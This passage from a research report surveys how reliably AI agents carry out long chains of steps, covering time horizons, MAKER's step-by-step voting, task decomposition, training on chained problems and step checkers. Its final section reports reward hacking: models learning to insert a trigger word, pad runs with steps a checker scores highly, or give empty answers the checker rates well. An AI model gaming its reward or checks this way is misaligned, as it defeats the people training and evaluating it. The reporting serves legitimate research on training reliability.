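Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the curve lacks. If an agent's hazard rate is constant, succeeding in both of two attempts at a two-hour task is exactly as likely as getting through four hours of equally hard work in one run. If the rate falls during a run, the last two hours of the long run are safer than the first two, so one long success is more likely than two short ones. If it rises, two short successes are more likely. Zhao shows that this comparison works even when tasks differ in difficulty, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

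In a related analysis that Zhao describes, Merlet Echavarría (October 2026) used METR's data to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. This length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao reasons that it would be four times shorter if the hazard rate were constant, and shorter still if the rate fell during a task. Taken at face value, the result therefore implies that the hazard rate rises during a task, whereas the Weibull fit seemed to show it falling.

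Zhao draws a more cautious conclusion. When Zhao compared runs made at different times in METR's older data, all five leading models had a rising hazard rate. In the newer data, three of five did. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models in the newer data showed a clear rise. Zhao found no clear fall in any version of the analysis either, though that may be because the data are noisy.

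Even these results assume that the first two hours of a four-hour task are as hard as a complete two-hour task. Zhao found that this can be false in experiments with nested arithmetic problems, where the same steps produced more errors in a longer problem. Agents may become less reliable as they work, or long tasks may be harder from the start, for example because they come with more files to read. METR's data fit both explanations equally well. METR records only whether a run succeeded, and Zhao proves that as long as such records are consistent with the assumption, no statistical method can use them to tell whether it is false.

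A test designer could write short and long tasks that begin the same way, with a fixed checkpoint after the shared part to record whether each run is still correct. If the agent does worse at the checkpoint on the long version, the long task is harder from the start. If it does equally well there and then begins to fail more often, the hazard rate is rising. Zhao points out that a test that already repeats its runs would need only a small change to do this. For a thousand-step recipe, the same records would show which part of the work to shorten or check more often.

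### Success every time

METR says that an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours falls somewhere between having an even chance on every ten-hour task and always succeeding on half of them while always failing on the rest. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the remainder. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its chance of succeeding four times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 35%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, that figure would be 6%.

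Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models when they reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Zhao reports that in 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a given task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent's record on a particular task is therefore a much better guide to its next attempt than the task's length, and retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

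Differences in difficulty between tasks also make the term "80% horizon" ambiguous. It could mean the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success rate across easy and hard tasks is 80%. Moss (February 2026), another analysis that Zhao describes, found that accounting for these differences changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

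### Why human minutes are not steps

Converting a time horizon into a number of steps requires assuming how long each step takes. At ten minutes a step, a thousand steps would take a person 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as a month of work. If agents' time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach that length in about seven months, at 50% reliability. With one-minute steps, the same month of work would contain 10,000 steps.

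The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A month of work for a newcomer might therefore take someone who knows the code one to four days. METR's figures are closer to the newcomer's time, and agents' success on these issues was in line with predictions based on the contractors' times.

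An agent's steps do not necessarily match a person's. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people, because they look up less and often write a whole program at once. An agent may write in one action what takes a person an hour of small edits and tests, and the chance that this action is wrong has little to do with how many edits the person made.

Tasks get harder for AI at an uneven rate as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty directly from the results instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A task that takes a person 30 minutes surely has more steps than one that takes three, so over that range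 the extra steps hardly reduced agents' success.

A task can also take a person a long time just because it is repetitive. METR reserves the term "thousand-hour task" for work that is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not qualify, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. GPT-5's running sum of 2,176 numbers would take a person about three hours at five seconds per number, but it would not count as a three-hour task, because it is easy to divide.

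## Splitting a task into a million checked steps

In November 2025, gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, got all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi right, although stronger models had failed at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called MAKER. It gave the model each move as a separate task and accepted an answer only after a vote among several attempts. A step here is one move, including writing down where all the disks are afterwards.

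### One move

The prompt for each move contains the rules of the puzzle, a three-disk example, the strategy described earlier, the current position and the previous move, but no moves before that. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

At step 950,202, for example, the previous move had involved disk 2, so the next had to move disk 1, the smallest. The model reasoned briefly and returned two lines. One gave the move as three numbers (disk 1, from peg 0, to peg 1), and the other listed the disks on each peg after the move. MAKER then put the accepted move and position into the next prompt. Since the model has to write out 20 disk numbers every time, it can fail by omitting a disk as well as by choosing a wrong move.

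Before counting an answer as a vote, a program checks that the move consists of three whole numbers and that the new position contains each disk exactly once. It discards any answer that fails either check or runs past 750 tokens. It doesn't check whether the move is legal, though that would take only a few lines of code, so the voting has to catch every illegal move.

MAKER does not repair badly formatted answers, because they often come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong. Long answers are also a sign of faulty reasoning. In one attempt at step 539,011, the model overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1. It found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

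For each move, MAKER collects valid answers until one has three more votes than any other, then accepts that answer. Three answers are enough if they all agree.

### The voting rule

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with each other. Voting stops when one side leads by k votes. With k = 3, the right answer might win with the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p^4 × (1 − p). Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^4 × p. The first is (p/(1 − p))^3 times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, and the ratio is always the same because the winner always has exactly k more votes. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and a step succeeds with probability

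1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues use the same formula. If p is 99%, a lead of three votes gives odds of about 970,000 to 1 that a step is correct. A thousand-step run then succeeds 99.9% of the time, but the full 20-disk puzzle succeeds only 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises the puzzle's success rate to 99%.

The actual model was more accurate than this. Its error rate was about one in 1,000, so without voting it would make about a thousand wrong moves in a million. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. The researchers had aimed for at least 95%, which a lead of three achieves if the error rate is below about one in 275.

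The table shows the lead that the formula requires for a 90% chance of completing the whole chain.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead for 1,000 steps | Lead for a million steps | Lead for a billion steps | Average votes per step in a million-step chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 23 | 40 | 57 | 200 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, so a chain a thousand times longer needs just a few more votes per step. MAKER still needed more than three million answers. The shortest answers in the first round were 256 tokens long, so it must have generated roughly 800 million tokens or more. Using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. According to Meyerson and colleagues, an expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never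 made a mistake, because it would still have had to answer a million times.

By this arithmetic, a model that is 99% accurate on each step could complete Schmidt's thousand steps 90% of the time if each answer needed a lead of only two votes. If the steps of a drug recipe were like moves in this puzzle, reliability would no longer be much of an obstacle.

### Errors that the votes share

The votes in the experiment were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when MAKER accepted long answers, especially if a program also repaired bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of the shared errors, which helped more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

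Step 10,241 still took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with disk 14, at the bottom, and ended with disk 2, at the top. In some attempts, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these attempts put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end, so the wrong votes were split between two answers and the right answer eventually won.

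If the model had misread the list 60% of the time and the wrong answers had all agreed, the right answer would have won only 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and less than 2% with a required lead of ten. More votes help only when the right answer is the most common one. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) traces this to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added, if they err independently and are each right more than half the time.

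Even rare shared errors can ruin a long chain. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model in which a shared failure sometimes changes every voter's error rate at once. Suppose nine voters each err 1% of the time, but on one step in 1,000 a confusing detail raises each voter's error rate to 90%. The majority is then wrong about once in 1,000 steps, rather than about once in 80 million without the confusing steps, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a majority error is about 37%.

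Steps that the model gets wrong repeatedly are hard to find in advance. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model work out the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. But a test of that size would probably miss a problem that affects one move in a million.

### A shorter puzzle that voting could not solve

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of split and the same three-vote lead to Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. The solver must swap two groups of n coloured pieces on a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the strategy. These are the results for GPT-5.2, with a remedy called LEAD in the last column.

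| Pieces in each group | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The model nearly always completed 288 moves but never 255, so the length of the chain cannot explain the difference. Pushkin and Abbé found that the model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. One such move is enough to block the whole solution. By contrast, the weaker model o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move in the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks.

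Splitting the task also makes a wrong move harder to undo. Each new call receives only the position, so it can't detect that an earlier call went wrong. This matters because agents often correct themselves. *MASIF* (2026) found that in systems of several agents, the agent that made an error also repaired it or worked around it in about 35% of cases. This was the main way those systems tolerated mistakes.

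LEAD restores some of that context. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. The system then tallies the current move that each attempt implies. A wrong move may cause a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. But if all the first votes agree on a wrong move, LEAD accepts it. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models have difficulty with largely different moves, so a vote among different models might get some of the remaining hard moves right.

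### What kind of task can be split this way

MAKER was given the strategy from the start, so the experiment tested only execution. Cognizant's AI lab built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin, and the company's summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), names planning and generating ideas as the next step.

The position of the disks and the previous move also tell the model everything it needs to choose the next move. A half-finished drug synthesis has no complete description like this, since an unrecorded impurity from step 400 may matter at step 900. Each move in the puzzle also has one right answer, so a program can compare the votes. In a laboratory, 60 and 65 degrees might both work, and the votes would split between them.

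As with Apple's test, an obvious objection is that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues answer, much as Apple's team did, that they wanted to study the model's own reasoning. The puzzle is also convenient because the right answer to every step is known.

That is a good reason to use the puzzle as a test, but it limits how far the result applies to real work. If a fixed rule determines every step, a programmer can usually turn the rule into code. MAKER's approach should be more useful when a step has a definite answer but requires reading, such as assigning an invoice item to a tax category.

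Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested work of this kind, without voting. The task was to determine the tax on 40 invented sales under simplified European rules. It had five parts, including classifying the goods and finding which country's rules apply. A single worker doing all five parts got 72% of the cases right, five workers with one part each got 77%, and two arrangements in between got 83%. The sample was small, and the advantage of the middle arrangements over the finest split did not reach the threshold Santos had set in advance, so the results provide little evidence about the best size of a part.

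In a second, more informative test by Santos, one part of the system returned a false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, but most in the more finely split ones, probably because workers with narrower tasks had less other information that could expose the mistake. MAKER's format check would not catch such a record either.

MAKER does not yet seem to have been demonstrated on real work. Cognizant's *Latest AI Research & Innovations* (2026), the lab's May update, reports no extension of it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a similar system for businesses that splits work into small actions and votes on each. It assumes that errors are independent and varied, and that the model gets each action right more than half the time. If the last assumption fails, the paper recommends splitting the action further or giving it to a stronger model. But someone first has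 to identify those actions, and a unanimous vote doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

### Why voting works better on small steps

Even voting after every turn barely helped in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues. One likely reason is that all the votes came from the same long conversation, so whatever caused an error in one attempt would probably cause errors in the others too. In MAKER, every vote starts from a short prompt that contains one position and no record of earlier mistakes.

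Voting also works poorly on long outputs, because two outputs count as the same vote only if they match completely. At 99% accuracy per move, a list of 1,000 moves is almost never entirely right, so getting enough correct lists to agree would take many attempts. According to the paper's cost formula, solving the million-step puzzle this way would cost about 11,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

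However, the formula does not require the smallest possible steps. At the same accuracy and a 90% target for the whole puzzle, blocks of ten moves would cost slightly less than single moves, because fewer votes need to succeed and a lead of three would be enough. Blocks of 100 would cost about twice as much. These estimates assume that a move is as easy in a block as it is alone, but Zhao's experiments suggest it may not be.

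Longer outputs are also more likely to have several correct versions. Two programs can do the same thing with different code, so a vote that compares text would count them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts added only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming problems and half a point on a test of calling software functions. It also reports that voting made results worse on questions that a model gets wrong more than half the time.

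### When the model makes the split

Meyerson and colleagues also had gpt-4.1-mini work out how to split up multiplication problems. In one set of calls, the model proposes ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine their answers. In another set, it votes on the proposals. The system repeats this until the parts are simple enough, then votes on the solutions and on how to combine them. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. The model found the split itself, though it must have seen well-known multiplication methods many times in training.

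*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method without voting. The model Llama 3 70B either classifies a problem as simple enough to solve directly or divides it into parts. A part can refer to the result of another, such as "reverse the list from part 1", and a scheduler then solves them in the right order. To solve a part, the model receives only its description, which must therefore include all the necessary data.

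Splitting did not help with small problems. In one task, the model had to take a particular letter from every word in a list and join the letters. When the prompt contained only examples from other kinds of task, splitting began to beat a vote among several direct attempts somewhere between 10 and 20 words. On a harder task, replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, splitting began to help between five and seven words.

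Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues prove that, if nothing repairs mistakes, splitting a problem can help only when the model is more likely to divide it and merge the results correctly than to solve the whole problem directly. Each part must also be easier than the whole. If a model divides a problem correctly 95% of the time, merges correctly 90% of the time, and solves each of two parts 96% of the time, it succeeds 79% of the time. Splitting then clearly helps a model that can solve the whole problem directly 50% of the time, but slightly hurts one that can do so 80% of the time.

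A recursive language model, the design behind the LongCoT-mini results described earlier, splits a task by writing a program. The software stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment and shows the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and first lines (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025, *Recursive Language Models*). The model writes code to look at pieces of the text, and the code can call more copies of a model to work on them. A short loop can make thousands of these calls and keep every result in memory, so the first copy never has to read or retype the results.

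The benefit depends on how much of the text matters. On a task that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself, 44 when it could write code, and 58 when the code could also call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. With up to three levels of calls, it scored 76. But on questions about 1,000 documents, which together were far too long for GPT-5's context window, a coding agent that kept the documents in files scored 94%, while the recursive system scored between 88% and 92%. For finding a few relevant passages, being able to search apparently matters more than calling more copies of the model.

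### When the split is wrong

A task can fail even if every part is done perfectly. Suppose a model is asked how many different people attended three meetings, and it splits the task into counting the people at each meeting and adding up the counts. Every count may be right and every vote unanimous, but anyone who went to two meetings is counted twice. The parts should have returned names instead of counts, and voting on each count can't reveal that mistake.

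A model that can see the original problem might notice an error in one of the parts, so Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues show it the problem again when it merges the results and tell it to fix any mistakes it finds. In some runs, a part had lost its data, and its description read only "reverse the following list" with no list after it. The model detected this during the merge and solved the whole task directly. This worked because the task was small enough to solve that way, which a thousand-step task would not be. More subtle errors in the parts often passed into the final answer.

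A system that can see the results of its first attempt can also choose a new split. Zhang and colleagues found that recursive language models often recovered from a bad first split, but that the first split still affected the overall score. Including an example of a good split in the prompt improved both the first split and the overall score, even when the example came from an unrelated task. Adding more levels can also create more opportunities for errors. The model Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and its score on one long-text test fell from 48% to 26% when the copies it called could write code and call further copies.

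Voting on how to split a task, as in the multiplication experiment, helps only if the model usually proposes a good split. Meyerson and colleagues add that plans are harder to compare than moves, because two good plans rarely match word for word and the model that judges whether they are equivalent can be wrong. Some tasks may not divide into simple parts. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues mention problems in the natural sciences as an example, and two of the fields in Schmidt's forecast, materials and climate, are natural sciences.

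## Training models to reason longer and to find their own errors

The systems in the previous section organize the work of an existing model differently. Developers can also train the model to stay accurate over longer chains of reasoning or to notice its own mistakes. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

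### Rewarding the answer or each step

An answer reward depends only on the final answer. For example, a model might get one point if its answer matches the answer key and none if it doesn't. A step reward comes from a checker that scores every step, so partly correct work earns some credit.

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of eight attempts is right, the average reward is one eighth. The software divides each attempt's difference from that average by the standard deviation, which gives the right attempt a weight of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The model becomes more likely to write every token of the right attempt and less likely to write the tokens of the others. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average, so every weight is zero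 and the model learns nothing from them.

If a problem has ten parts and the model gets each part right 63% of the time, it solves the whole problem 1% of the time, so 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer. A group gives no training signal when its attempts all succeed or all fail, which for G attempts with success rate p has probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, as Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) note in *VeriGate*. With 20 parts instead of ten, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a right answer. The signal from a reward for the final answer therefore weakens exponentially as the chain gets longer.

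This already happens with ordinary mathematics problems. On one hard set, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters earned no reward on 79% of the problems, and after one pass of training it still earned none on 78%.

Even when some attempts succeed, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't. An attempt with nine correct parts and an error in the tenth scores the same as one that is wrong throughout, and a successful attempt is rewarded for its unnecessary steps as well as its useful ones. Rewarding each step would solve both problems, but only if the checker can judge the steps.

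### Training on chains of short problems

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) kept the answer reward but began with short chains, on which success is common. The chains consist of school-level word problems. In one example, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and Betty needs $5 more to buy it. The third problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter, which James writes to each of two friends twice a week, making 1,040 pages a year. The model gets all three problems at once and earns a reward only if the last answer is right.

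The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They also trained with only single problems and with only five-problem chains, using the same amount of computation each time.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of five | Trained on gradually longer chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
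| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Training only on chains of five didn't help even with chains of five, because too few attempts earned a reward. Training on gradually longer chains nearly tripled accuracy at that length.

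The model also did better on chains of six to eight problems, which it had never seen in training, but it still got only 2% to 4% of them right. Its 9.8% accuracy at length five matches a constant success rate of 63% per problem, which would predict about 6%, 4% and 2% at lengths six, seven and eight. Accuracy therefore did not collapse beyond the trained lengths, but it was far too low for the model to be reliable over even eight steps, counting each school-level problem as one step.

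Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems, so the p^n rule predicts 69% for chains of two, but it solved only 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, and that training on single problems doesn't teach them. Even when each model had up to 128 attempts per chain, the one trained on longer chains solved more chains than the one trained on single problems, so it had probably learned something new and not just become more consistent.

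The ten-part example shows why training on shorter chains first helps. Suppose that training has raised the chance of getting the first nine parts right to 90%. The model then solves the whole problem 57% of the time, and about 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. Using a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues prove that with this approach, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows only in proportion to chain length. The proof assumes that the AI model doesn't get worse at shorter chains as training continues.

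*R-Horizon*, which appeared in the same month and was presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, applied a similar idea to competition mathematics. It replaces a number in one problem with an expression that uses the answer to the previous problem. If the previous answer is 12 and the next problem contains the number 7, the prompt defines that number as "the previous answer minus 5". The researchers trained R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and counted a test chain as solved only if every answer in it was right.

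| Training data | MATH500, single problems | MATH500, chains of eight | AIME 2024, single problems | AIME 2024, chains of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 93.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% | 16.4% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 57.9% | 16.7% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% | 65.4% | 34.1% |
| Chains of two, reward only if both answers are right | 95.0% | 26.8% | 64.6% | 38.8% |
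| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 62.9% | 34.8% |

Here training carried over to longer chains much better. The model trained on chains of four solved half of the chains of eight. If it got each problem right 94.6% of the time, independently, it would solve 64% of them, so this training closed most of the gap. (The comparison is rough, because the chains use only some of the problems.)

*R-Horizon* also examined how the models check their own work. Before training on chains, they mostly rechecked only the current problem, and on more than half of the problems they never went back to an earlier one. After this training, they looked further back and did so more often. They also spread their reasoning more evenly over the chain, instead of using too much of it on the first problems.

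Rewarding the model only when both answers were right helped more than rewarding it for the last answer alone. The researchers could check both answers because each step came from a separate problem with a known answer. Without known answers for the intermediate steps, a similar reward would need a checker that can judge unfamiliar work.

### Early results on step checking and self-correction

The best-known early work on step checkers is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. As *G3PO* (2026) explains, the motive was that an answer checker can reward a right answer reached through flawed logic. People had to label individual steps, which took a lot of work. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the resulting dataset, are wrong.

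Later researchers generated step labels automatically. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the resulting checkers for estimating whether a step could still lead to the right final answer rather than whether the step is correct.

In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made step checkers look less necessary. It learned to write long chains of thought without one, using rewards for the answer and its format, a result that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls surprising. Rewarding the answer may be enough for problems with a definite answer that a strong model sometimes gets right, but it is of little use for proofs, which may have no final number to check.

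Another influential 2023 paper, by Huang and colleagues, was titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes the early findings that models did worse on school-level word problems after reviewing and revising their answers without outside feedback. This can happen even if a model fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. If it gets 80 out of 100 problems right, then fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, it gains four correct answers but loses eight.

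*Detection Is Not Enough* found that better error detection does not guarantee better answers. None of its methods for acting on detected errors improved accuracy significantly. In about two thirds of the failures, the written solution contained no false equation, so checking the arithmetic line by line could not have caught the mistake.

### Training a model to criticize its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the clearest sign that self-correction has improved since 2023. To build it, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to check proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The checker had to list each proof's faults and score the proof, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

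Under this reward, the checker could get full marks on a proof that deserved a 0 by giving it a 0 and inventing a fault to justify the score. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to rate whether the listed faults were real and serious enough for the score. They multiplied the first checker's reward by this rating, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker produced these ratings, so they are not independent evidence that the lists improved.

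Next they trained a model to write proofs and had the checker grade them. At first, when the model assessed its own proof straight after writing it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that the proof counted for 76% and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults and 0 if the model calls it perfect.

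As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the checker needed new training examples. The researchers had it examine each proof many times and used the second checker to confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

The trained model could improve its own proofs by criticizing and rewriting them up to seven times. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used far more computation. They started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and repeatedly rewrote the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or they reached 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant.

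So a model can correct its own errors without outside help while it works on a problem, if its training has rewarded accurate self-criticism. That training still had to start with mathematicians judging which proofs were good. The 64 checks also come from a single model, so they could all miss the same error.

### How many errors model checkers miss

Models are fairly good at checking solutions to short, easy problems. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports that its checker accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions to school-level word problems and rejected 11.4% of correct ones.

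Checkers differ more on harder mathematics. In a study by Pandit and colleagues, experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in olympiad solutions written by leading models of 2025. GPT-5 was the best checker. Its accuracy on individual steps was 86.5%, averaged over right and wrong steps, but only 70.6% when it had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there was none. Weak checkers accepted nearly everything. Letting a checker reason for longer helped, but a majority vote among several quick judgments did not.

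A stricter checker can catch more errors but may raise more false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a strict step-by-step checker on 21 proofs. The checker caught all 10 invalid proofs, including some that ordinary prompting had accepted, but it also rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones.

The best recent evidence on longer chains comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which collected real runs by agents, mostly in software engineering and general computer use. The runs averaged about 30 steps and went up to 200, counting each thought and action plus the computer's response as one step. People marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six leading models then tried to find it. The highest accuracy was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer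 use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

A model got no credit for naming the step just before or after the right one, and the models were better at telling that a run had failed than at finding where, so these results do not mean that they missed about 70% of errors. Still, a system that goes back to the last good step has to know which step that is. Finding the first mistake early also helps. In the software runs, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% after a wrong one. The difference is partly because later steps build on the bad result, and self-conditioning may add to it.

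Rahman and colleagues then trained their own checker, called Scout, on the labelled runs. It has only 4 billion parameters but found the first mistake in a run more accurately than the leading models did, so training on the right examples apparently matters more for this skill than size. The training reward multiplied the share of right steps that Scout accepted by the share of wrong steps that it caught, so a checker that approved everything would earn zero rather than the half marks an average would give. When Scout chose among several runs of the same task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of terminal use and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software test.

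Feedback from outside the model may matter even more. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a mistake. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which show a software agent what is wrong and later confirm the fix.

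The same checker can also catch a smaller share of errors as the models it checks get stronger, because their mistakes are subtler. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, and that stronger ones do so less often. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that one checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models it checked got stronger. If the same rates applied to single steps, a model with a 1% error rate would have a 4% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncaught error if the checker caught 68% of errors, and a 0.02% chance if it caught 17%. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the checker would do little to improve its reliability.

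### Learning to satisfy the checker

During training, a checker's mistakes matter most if the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. In another, the checker approved wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to use the word and got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker.

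Step checkers contain similar loopholes by accident. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that learned to edit videos. It earned one reward for the finished video and another, from a model, for the quality of each step. After the thirtieth training update, the step reward kept rising while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent had apparently learned to fill its limited number of turns with steps that the checker scored highly. It ran out of turns in 44.1% of its runs, compared with 0.3% when it was rewarded only for the finished video.

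*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a model whose only source of reward was a step checker learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that the checker rated highly. This may be partly because an empty answer contains no wrong steps.

One remedy researchers have tried is to use step rewards only at the beginning of training. When the video researchers reduced the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agent did about as well as with the outcome reward alone on three kinds of task, and better on the fourth. Agrawal and colleagues instead use step scores only for problems on which every attempt has failed, where the answer reward gives the model nothing to learn from. They also compare steps only with others in the same group, so a trick that raises every score equally is not rewarded. They report that this improved average accuracy on six tests by about 20%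 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

Developers can also keep improving the checker during training, as Shao and colleagues did for proofs. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a second model to write errors that the checker would miss, while training the checker to catch them. With the improved checker, accuracy on mathematics problems was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

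Occasional access to a perfect checker may not be enough. In the controlled experiments with planted loopholes, researchers had to use a correct checker on every second training update to prevent collapse, and the model still kept producing the trigger. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against this problem during training, each on one task or a few models. It is therefore unclear how well any of these remedies would work for long tasks in a laboratory. (Cheating by agents in actual work is a related problem, which a later section covers.)

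### Whether the written steps are the real ones

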